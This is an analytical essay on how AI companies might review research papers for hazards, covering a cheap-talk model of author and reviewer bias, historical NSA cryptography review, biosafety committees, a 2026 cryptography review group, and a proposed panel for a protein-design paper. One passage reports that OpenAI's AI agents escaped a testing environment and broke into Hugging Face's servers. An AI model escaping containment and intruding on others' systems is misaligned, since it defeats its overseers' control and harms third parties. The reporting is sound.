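| Reviewer's lean towards the author (*r*) | Messages, mild bias | Public loss, mild bias | Messages, strong bias | Public loss, strong bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
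| −0.1 (wants extra restriction) | 1 | 0.093 | 1 | 0.093 |
| 0 (neutral) | 2 | 0.061 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.041 | 1 | 0.093 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 0.038 | 1 | 0.106 |
| 0.2 | Author tells all | 0.040 | 2 | 0.101 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.221 | Author tells all | 0.160 |

One message means that the author says the same thing whatever the hazard.

### When sympathy helps

Some sympathy from the reviewer helps when the author's bias is mild. If the reviewer leans towards the author by 0.15, the author's report distinguishes three grades of hazard instead of two, and the public's loss falls from 0.061 to 0.038. A lean of 0.2 makes the author completely candid, but the reviewer then restricts every paper by 0.2 too little. Compared with a lean of 0.15, this extra leniency slightly outweighs the benefit of the added information.

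When the author's bias is strong, a reviewer's sympathy for the author increases the loss. A neutral reviewer learns nothing from the author and restricts every paper by 0.5, for a loss of 0.083. A reviewer who leans towards the author by 0.2 learns something, but misuses it badly enough to raise the loss to 0.101. A reviewer who fully shares the author's wishes learns everything the author knows, yet the loss is almost twice that of the neutral reviewer.

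Complete sympathy becomes worse than neutrality when *b* reaches about 0.29, and even partial sympathy stops being useful at about 0.35. *Delegation in Teams* (Arve and Honryo, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a manager who hands a decision to one team member, who must then get information from the others. If everyone's biases are small, the manager should choose the person best placed to communicate with the rest, but if the biases are large, it is safer to choose someone whose aims are close to the manager's own.

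A company will seldom know how biased its authors are. If half its papers came from mildly biased authors and half from strongly biased ones, a reviewer who leaned towards the authors by 0.1 would do slightly better than either a neutral reviewer or one who leaned by 0.2. The average loss would be 0.067, compared with 0.072 for the neutral reviewer and 0.070 for the one who leaned by 0.2.

A reviewer who fully shares the author's wishes makes the same decision the author would have made, so the company could abolish review and let authors decide. With a mild bias, the loss would then be 0.040, much lower than with a neutral reviewer and barely higher than with the best sympathetic one. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) makes the general point that a manager should let a better-informed subordinate decide, instead of asking for advice, unless their aims are too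 far apart. The model supports sympathetic reviewers most clearly when the author's bias is moderate. At *b* = 0.3, the loss is 0.066 with a reviewer who leans by 0.15, compared with 0.083 with a neutral reviewer and 0.090 if authors decide.

The strict reviewer in the first row has the opposite problem. Authors tell this reviewer nothing, so every paper gets a restriction of 0.6, which is far too much for harmless papers and too little for the worst ones. A neutral reviewer would have given a paper with a hazard of 0.95 a restriction of 0.95 if its author had a mild bias, because the author would have admitted the danger. A company that appoints someone hostile to publication in order to be safe may therefore restrict its most dangerous papers less than it would with a neutral reviewer.

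Averages can also hide the worst mistakes. With a mildly biased author, the neutral reviewer restricts a paper just below the 0.9 boundary by only 0.45, about half of what it needs, while the fully sympathetic reviewer is never short by more than 0.2. Partial candour can be dangerous when the reviewer is inclined to be generous. With a strongly biased author, the reviewer who leans by 0.2 restricts the same paper by only 0.25, which is 0.65 too little. A neutral reviewer who ignored the author would never be short by more than 0.5.

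### Checking, rules and penalties

A reviewer of a machine learning paper can often run the code, which limits how far authors can lie, though they can still leave things out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes theories in which people can withhold information but not lie from theories of cheap talk, in which they can say anything. When people can't lie, withholding information may still reveal it. The reviewer assumes the worst about an author who shows no test results, so authors with good results show them, then authors with fairly good results do the same, until only authors with the worst results have a reason to withhold them.

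That reasoning fails if the reviewer doesn't know there is anything to show. Adams and Ferreira note that directors may not know what information they need, which makes it hard to punish a chief executive for withholding it. Penalties for concealment in hazard review would be similarly hard to enforce, because a reviewer can't tell a team that hid a test result from one that never ran the test. A heavy penalty might even discourage teams from running the test. Even so, checks and penalties would make authors more candid with any reviewer, which weakens the case for choosing a sympathetic one.

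The company could also question two coauthors separately. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) explains in lecture notes on cheap talk that a decision-maker with two informed advisers can sometimes get the whole truth by responding to any disagreement in a way that both would dislike. But coauthors who share an office could easily agree on a story first.

A bigger omission is that the model's reviewer can't make binding promises. Wolitzky points out that a decision-maker who commits to a rule in advance can achieve more. Suppose the company lets authors choose any restriction of at least 0.2. With a mild bias, the public's loss falls to about 0.029, and with a strong bias and a minimum of 0.4, it is about 0.075. Both figures are lower than for any reviewer in the table, and the rule doesn't depend on anyone's candour. But the company has to know the authors' bias to set the right minimum, and someone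 still has to decide what a restriction of 0.2 means for a particular paper, such as one about proteins.

In the model, the author and reviewer also meet only once. In a company they may deal with each other for years, so an author caught hiding a hazard can expect stricter review of the next paper, and a reviewer who punishes an honest admission with a needlessly long delay will hear fewer admissions.

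The loss formula treats delaying a paper a year too long and releasing it a year too early as equally bad, which few people would accept if the early release helped someone make a toxin. It also allows restriction to fall below zero, which is impossible for a real paper. Ruling that out would cut the fully sympathetic reviewer's loss in the mild case from 0.040 to about 0.035, the lowest in the column. The small differences between neighbouring rows therefore matter less than the contrast between mild and strong bias.

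### Where trust would come in

The model does not account for legitimacy. In the model, an author confides in a reviewer because the two want nearly the same restriction, and would do so even if the reviewer were rude. That agreement causes both the candour and the loss of independence, so the company can't have one without the other. Research on procedural justice suggests that authors may also tell a reviewer more because the reviewer treats them fairly. If so, a company could get the information without compromising on *r*. The health physicists in Huising's study seem to have managed something like this by doing useful chores for scientists while still correcting their habits.

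Trust might also affect which equilibrium people reach. The table assumes the best one, in which author and reviewer share an understanding of what "very dangerous" means. As Jain and Roy acknowledge, another equilibrium always exists, in which the author says nothing useful and the reviewer doesn't listen. Two people who distrust each other could get stuck in that one even if their aims were close. The loss would then be 0.083 with a neutral reviewer, whatever the author's bias.

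Authors may also misjudge the reviewer's aims, although the model assumes they know them. Suppose the sincere company lawyer is neutral, but mildly biased authors think she wants 0.1 more restriction than a paper deserves. They will tell her nothing, which raises the public's loss from 0.061 to 0.083. They would tell more to a fellow researcher with the same aims if they judged those aims correctly. This is probably the best argument from the model for choosing reviewers by profession, but it depends on authors judging their colleagues' aims more accurately than lawyers' aims. The jealous colleague, whose motives the authors misread, is a reason to doubt that they do.

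### Do people tell sympathetic listeners more?

Laboratory experiments support the basic prediction. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), describes several. In the first, by Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, four senders and four receivers were paired at random in each of twelve rounds. The sender knew which of four states was true and sent a message, and the receiver chose an action that determined what both earned. Senders passed on more information when their interests were closer to the receivers'. Cai and Wang later found the same pattern with five states.

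But when Cai and Wang made the conflict so large that messages should have been useless, senders told the truth, and receivers believed them, more than the theory predicts. A strict hazard reviewer might therefore still learn something from authors. Receivers can also lose by believing too much. In an experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, buyers believed sellers' optimistic claims and often paid more than an asset was worth. A hazard reviewer could be just as gullible about an author's assurance that a method is harmless.

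These experiments varied how closely the two sides' financial interests aligned, and didn't test whether the sender liked or respected the receiver. They are good evidence that shared interests bring candour, but premise 3 is the different claim that acceptance brings candour.

Evidence from real companies is less direct. In *Friendly Boards and Innovation*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied American companies between 1990 and 2004. They called a board friendly if at least one director had a social tie to the chief executive, through education or activities outside work. Companies with one such outside director produced 7.5% more patents than companies with none, and their patents received 10.4% more citations. The comparison accounts for research and development spending, so higher spending doesn't explain the difference. The difference was larger in companies that needed more advice,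 as one would expect if chief executives were sharing information and getting useful help in return.

But patents don't show what a chief executive told the directors. Kang and colleagues accept that friendly directors may also have helped by monitoring less, which would leave chief executives freer to take risks. That might be good for innovation, but a company should fear the same leniency from a friendly hazard reviewer.

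Their result also depended on where the two people had met. Ties from having worked for the same employer had no significant effect on innovation. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that such relationships can involve tension and competition. An in-house reviewer's ties to an author usually come from work, so they may bring less candour than the friendly-board theory predicts.

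## Mixed panels and outside experts

A company can put fellow researchers on a panel with other experts, send the work to people it doesn't employ, or do both. DeepMind's AlphaFold committee included people from different professions, but it belonged to the company. Cryptographers, a university and the US government have tried other arrangements, which differ in who chose the reviewers, how much the reviewers saw and whether they could stop a paper.

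### The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's results

By November 2026 Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models to obtain a set of results on lattice cryptography, which builds encryption from mathematical problems about regular grids of points. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to protect data from future quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers two weeks later.

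The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on the same day as the papers. The most alarming result was a quantum attack on the mathematics behind both standards. The group concluded that attacking the standards themselves this way would take vastly more computation than known attacks, which are already far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to break the smallest versions.

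Cryptographers were worried by how slowly the attack's running time grows. A system of this kind has *k* components, each of size *n*. For a fixed *k*, the running time is roughly *n* to the power of log *n*, which rises much more slowly with *n* than they had believed. The attack therefore gains most as *n* grows, but both standards keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by raising *k*. A machine learning researcher who knew only that someone had found a much faster attack on the mathematics of two national standards might have wanted to hold the paper. It took specialists to recognize that the attack was no immediate threat, and they added that someone will probably improve it soon.

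Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) gives an AI-written summary of how the group began, as described by Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation. Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa of EPFL, a Swiss university, founded it to coordinate AI companies, academics and the US standards agency, NIST. About 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic then sent out roughly 26 results.

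The Cryptography Incident Review Group's website lists 21 members who serve in a personal capacity. Most work at universities, and a few have ties to companies such as IBM and the investment firm a16z. Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, was the first to announce the group but added that it was "not an Anthropic group", according to Otto (2026) in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*.

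The members were therefore fairly independent of the authors and their employer, but less so of the field. One of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky, had helped design both standards, so a damning verdict would have counted against his own work. Anthropic published the attack, so anyone who suspects that this softened the group's judgement can check that judgement. Outsiders could not have done so if the company had withheld the paper on the group's advice.

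The group advises on how to disclose a break in a cryptographic system and whom to tell. As Otto notes, its website did not specify whether the group had any formal authority, and Anthropic published the papers itself. Drake considered the exercise a net positive, and the organisers hope to turn the group into an independent nonprofit. But the group supported publication, so the exercise did not show how Anthropic's researchers would have responded to a request to withhold something.

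The review did leak. Anthropic had planned to publish on 25 November, moved the date to the 27th because of Thanksgiving, and then moved it to the 30th. Over the weekend, people speculated online that an AI company had broken widely used encryption. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague posts from employees and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings. Drake blamed carelessness. He thought too many people had the results, and that they should have discussed them on an encrypted service such as Signal instead of Slack. The leaks produced only rumours, but leaking a working attack would have been more serious.

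Five days after the papers came out, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and decided not to publish their methods. Their statement mentions no academic panel. The review group judged results that the public could read, while the companies worked with officials to settle the harder case of results too dangerous to publish. Those officials may be well informed, but the government also breaks codes, so it has its own interest in which weaknesses become public.

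### Voluntary review by the National Security Agency

American cryptographers had objected to that interest decades earlier. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, began to worry in the 1970s about what universities were publishing. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the quarrels that followed. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that papers at its symposium might break arms export law. The next year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or face a fine and two years in prison. The office gave no justification and withdrew the order after protests.

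The NSA's director then asked the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to look for a compromise, according to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984). The council set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel.

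The study group wrote rules for review and did not judge papers itself. It considered requiring authors to submit everything on cryptography to the NSA but rejected the idea, partly because it couldn't tell how much secrecy was necessary. Its members had no security clearances and had not asked for any. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

Under the rules they proposed, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The agency would return each manuscript promptly and explain any changes it wanted "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or comply. Only Davida dissented. He feared that a voluntary system would become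 compulsory, and doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge directly useful against real systems.

Sources disagree on how researchers responded. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers that had gone through the procedure by 1982. The NSA objected to two, and the parties resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce called the procedure a failure, quoting a 1982 book that described it as "all but officially ignored" by the people it was meant for. He also mentioned a scientist who turned down a government grant because he feared the NSA's control.

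Forty-six papers is a lot for a field that published fewer than 100 a year, so "ignored" looks too strong. But the count doesn't show that cooperation was widespread. MIT already routinely sent all its cryptography papers to the NSA, and a few institutions like it could account for many of the 46. The count also doesn't show what authors left out of the papers they submitted.

The low rate of objections probably helped. Authors who expect the reviewer to object to only 2 papers in 46 risk little by sending theirs. Pierce's account of earlier American experiments with voluntary censorship suggests that a narrow scope also helps. A broad scheme for the press largely failed in the First World War, while newspapers generally complied with a narrow code in the Second World War that named the kinds of military information at stake. Google's list of sensitive topics, which ran from face analysis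 to insurance, was closer to the broad scheme.

The NSA was not satisfied either. It mainly feared a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that might get through review and do serious damage. A voluntary review that runs alongside a journal's own is least effective against such a paper, because its author has the most to gain from publishing quickly. Wallerstein also warned against copying the arrangement elsewhere. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and one government agency that understood their work. Machine learning has no such close-knit group of researchers and no equivalent agency.

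### Committees with power over the money

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review assesses projects before the research begins. In 2021, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein and his colleagues described its first year. Researchers applying to a Stanford AI grant programme had to write a short statement of the risks their project posed to society and what they would do about them. A panel of Stanford faculty from several disciplines read the statements, suggested changes and sometimes asked for another draft. The programme released the money only after the researchers had completed the process.

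The panel reviewed 41 proposals. In a survey afterwards, all the researchers who responded were willing to go through the review again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure runs from 37% to 77%. The answers are still encouraging, because the panel included people from outside computer science and had real power over the applicants.

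But the panel's requests were fairly easy to meet. A researcher with a proposal can add a safeguard or change a dataset with little effort, whereas one with a finished paper could lose a year's work. The panel also saw only what applicants could foresee. The protein-design team could not have described an alarming test result in a grant application, because it hadn't yet run the test.

US rules for biology go further into the work itself. A federal policy issued in 2014 covered experiments with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins that could, for example, make a pathogen spread more easily. It applied to institutions that accepted federal money for life science research, and each had to appoint a review committee with these features:

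- It had at least five members, with a wide enough range of expertise to assess the institution's research.
- Its members understood biosafety, biosecurity and the relevant government policies.
- Anyone who took part in the project or had a direct financial interest in it had to step aside, except to give information the committee asked for.

The committee and the lead scientist drew up a plan for reducing the risks, which the funding agency had to approve. The plan could cover how and when the scientist would communicate the results, so the committee had some influence over publication, backed by the threat of losing federal money. Scientists could appeal within their institution.

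The exception for answering questions is sensible because it keeps an insider's knowledge available without giving the insider a vote. The financial rule would be harder to apply at an AI company. If owning company shares counted as a direct financial interest in a paper, Anthropic would have to disqualify nearly all of its staff.

The policy's legal status became uncertain in 2025. A broader replacement, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the new policy within 120 days. A company can copy the membership rules whatever their current legal force, but without a funding agency's backing, the committee would have only the powers the company gave it.

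### OpenAI's dismissals and contact with outsiders

Outside experts can judge only what insiders are allowed to share with them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. METR's technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher.

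About a month later OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak wrote on social media that the company had told him it was over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak received this explanation only verbally, and that the reason OpenAI gave Wang was that she had accessed an executive's email.

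In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintained that they had stayed within the mandates of their jobs. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its internal policies as it went along. By their account, Balesni had been working with people at other companies to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang, they said, had received access to the executive's email for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

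OpenAI rejected this account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Employers have ordinary reasons to keep personnel matters private, and the researchers have an interest in protecting their reputations.

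The two sides disagree about whether the policies were clear, and this disagreement matters most for hazard review. OpenAI invited METR in, decided which employees could talk to it and what they could say, and later judged whether those employees had followed its rules. A company that asks a biosecurity expert to review a paper would have the same powers. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell outsiders very little. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with external safety organisations, which would help whichever side is right about what happened.

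Three researchers who had come to OpenAI from safety work at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research wrote a letter urging the company to keep its promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's. Their letter is evidence that some researchers want outside experts involved. However, the dispute was not about publishing a paper, and their backgrounds may have made them unusually comfortable with outside contact.

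### A panel for the protein-design paper

To do better than these examples, the company with the cheap method for adapting protein-design models could appoint three people to judge the hazard. Two would be fellow researchers from distant teams, at least one of whom knows protein design, so that the authors see a colleague rather than someone protecting the company's interests. The third would be an outside biosecurity expert, paid a fixed fee whatever the verdict.

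The three would judge only whether publishing the paper, or any part of it, could help someone cause serious harm. A lawyer would separately state in writing whether publication would break a law or contract or expose the company to claims. Communications staff could comment on the title and the press release but would have no vote. The table shows who would handle each issue in this invented paper.

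| Part of the work | For the hazard reviewers | For the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Does it restore abilities that the model's developers removed? | Does the original model's licence permit publication? |
| Sentence admitting possible misuse | Is it accurate, and does it point attackers to anything new? | Could a plaintiff use it against the company? |
| Results from patients' antibody sequences | Could someone recover the patients' data? | Did the patients agree to this use? |
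| Alarming test result, left out of the draft | Who needs a warning before publication? | Does any contract restrict sharing it? |

Judging hazard separately from legal and commercial concerns would let authors know why their paper was held. If the panel cleared a paper and the company still held it, the company would have to record the delay as legal or commercial. A team told that its paper is dangerous could then believe it, whereas DeepMind's scientists might doubt such a warning after years of commercial embargoes.

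The separation makes it harder for a company to call an embarrassing paper hazardous as a way of suppressing it, though the company can still suppress the paper. Some issues are both legal and hazard-related, since export law exists partly to prevent harm, and a lawyer may be the first to notice a danger. She should be able to send her concern to the panel, as anyone else in the company could, and the panel should decide whether it is serious.

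The company lawyer's duty to her client is a harder problem. If the panel states in writing that a method is dangerous and the company publishes anyway, the finding could seriously damage the company's case in court. She may advise the company not to ask for a finding. The company would have to commit to using the panel before any particular paper comes up, because once one does, following her advice may be in the company's interest. American professional rules generally let a lawyer break confidence to prevent "reasonably certain" death or serious injury, but a stranger's possible misuse of a protein model would seldom qualify.

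#### Signed reasons

Each reviewer would sign a short explanation and give it to the authors. Timnit Gebru's managers read her a list of criticisms from reviewers she could not identify. With signed explanations, she would have known whom to answer. Signing also makes it harder for a jealous colleague to conceal their role in a committee's decision.

Having to sign their reviews may make reviewers timid, especially a junior researcher who has to reject a famous researcher's paper. The company could give reviewers' names only to the authors and whoever hears an appeal, but the junior researcher would still be exposed to the person she most fears. A precise explanation of a hazard can also be hazardous. A memo showing which step restores the missing knowledge about viruses would be more useful to an attacker than the draft, so it should go only to people who have already read the draft.

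The lawyer's reasons need to be handled differently, because the company might lose legal privilege over her full analysis if she shared it with the outside specialist. She could give the authors a signed page that names the law or contract involved and the change she wants, and keep the rest for the company. Authors would find this page less persuasive than a full argument, and some would suspect that the missing part was about publicity.

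#### Who steps aside

Coauthors, recent collaborators, close friends, direct rivals and the team's own managers would not vote. The police study suggests excluding managers, since officers' own commanders upheld the fewest complaints. The panel would lose some expertise, because the people who understand a new method best have often worked with its inventors. As a compromise, it could follow the American rule for biology committees, under which those people answer the panel's questions and then leave the room. Even this may be impractical in a small field. If a company has eight protein researchers who have all written papers together, it would have to borrow someone from a university and accept another possible leak.

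#### Cost, delay and leaks

Full review of every paper would be wasteful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company writes 300 papers a year and the biosecurity expert or another specialist spends 20 minutes on a summary of each. That takes 100 hours. If 12 papers go on to the full panel and each of the three reviewers spends 15 hours per paper, the panel needs another 540 hours. The total is about a third of one full-time job, which an AI company can easily afford. The company is more likely to be short of specialists who understand both proteins and machine learning and are available when a paper needs review.

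A specialist should do the first sorting because fellow researchers may not recognise a hazard outside their field. But a biologist could miss the hazard in the paper about electrical signals from payment cards, so the summaries would need to go to experts in several fields. Each added recipient makes a leak more likely, as the cryptographers found. The company could send the summaries widely and send the full drafts only to the three panel members, over an encrypted service.

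A deadline would limit the delay. When the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, gave the cryptographer Leonard Adleman a grant in 1980, it asked him to hold back any result that might need classifying, provided that officials finished their review within sixty days. The protein panel could work to the same limit. If it missed the deadline, one extension, with signed reasons, seems better than releasing a paper that nobody had cleared or letting slow reviewers block it indefinitely. The team would also have to agree not to post the paper to a preprint server while it waited, or the review would have the weakness that worried the NSA.

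#### Disagreements and appeals

The panel needs a rule for disagreements. One option is to let any member require cuts or a delay of up to sixty days, but require two votes, including the specialist's, to withhold the paper for longer. This prevents two enthusiastic colleagues from outvoting the only person who knows about toxins.

It also gives much power to a specialist whose profession may make her overcautious, and authors who expect this may become guarded. In the cheap-talk model, authors tell a reviewer nothing once they think her aims are too far from theirs. Having the fellow researchers interview the team might help, but the team would know that its answers reach the specialist. How candid teams are would then depend on how she behaved over several papers. She could earn some goodwill by clearing harmless papers quickly and telling teams which laboratory obstacles make a frightening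 method less dangerous than it looks.

She and the team would also need permission to talk to each other. Before the review starts, the company should write down who may contact her, how, and about which material, and promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer within those limits. Narrow permission would prevent her from following up on an unexpected result. Broad permission could let trade secrets out, but the company could reduce that risk with a confidentiality agreement, as long as it let her warn the authorities about an imminent danger.

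Appeals would go to someone outside the authors' and reviewers' reporting lines, such as a retired scientist whom the company's board appoints for a fixed term. The Public Cryptography Study Group similarly let the NSA choose only two of the five members of its appeal committee. The board still represents the company, so this appointee would be more independent of research managers than of shareholders. An appeal also takes more time and lets another person see the draft.

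Authors will normally appeal only against refusals, and nobody represents the people whom a wrongly approved paper might injure. If only authors could appeal, the process would correct excessive caution but not excessive leniency. The specialist should therefore be able to appeal against an approval as well, and the paper should stay unpublished until the appeal is over. This may infuriate authors whose work two colleagues have already cleared.
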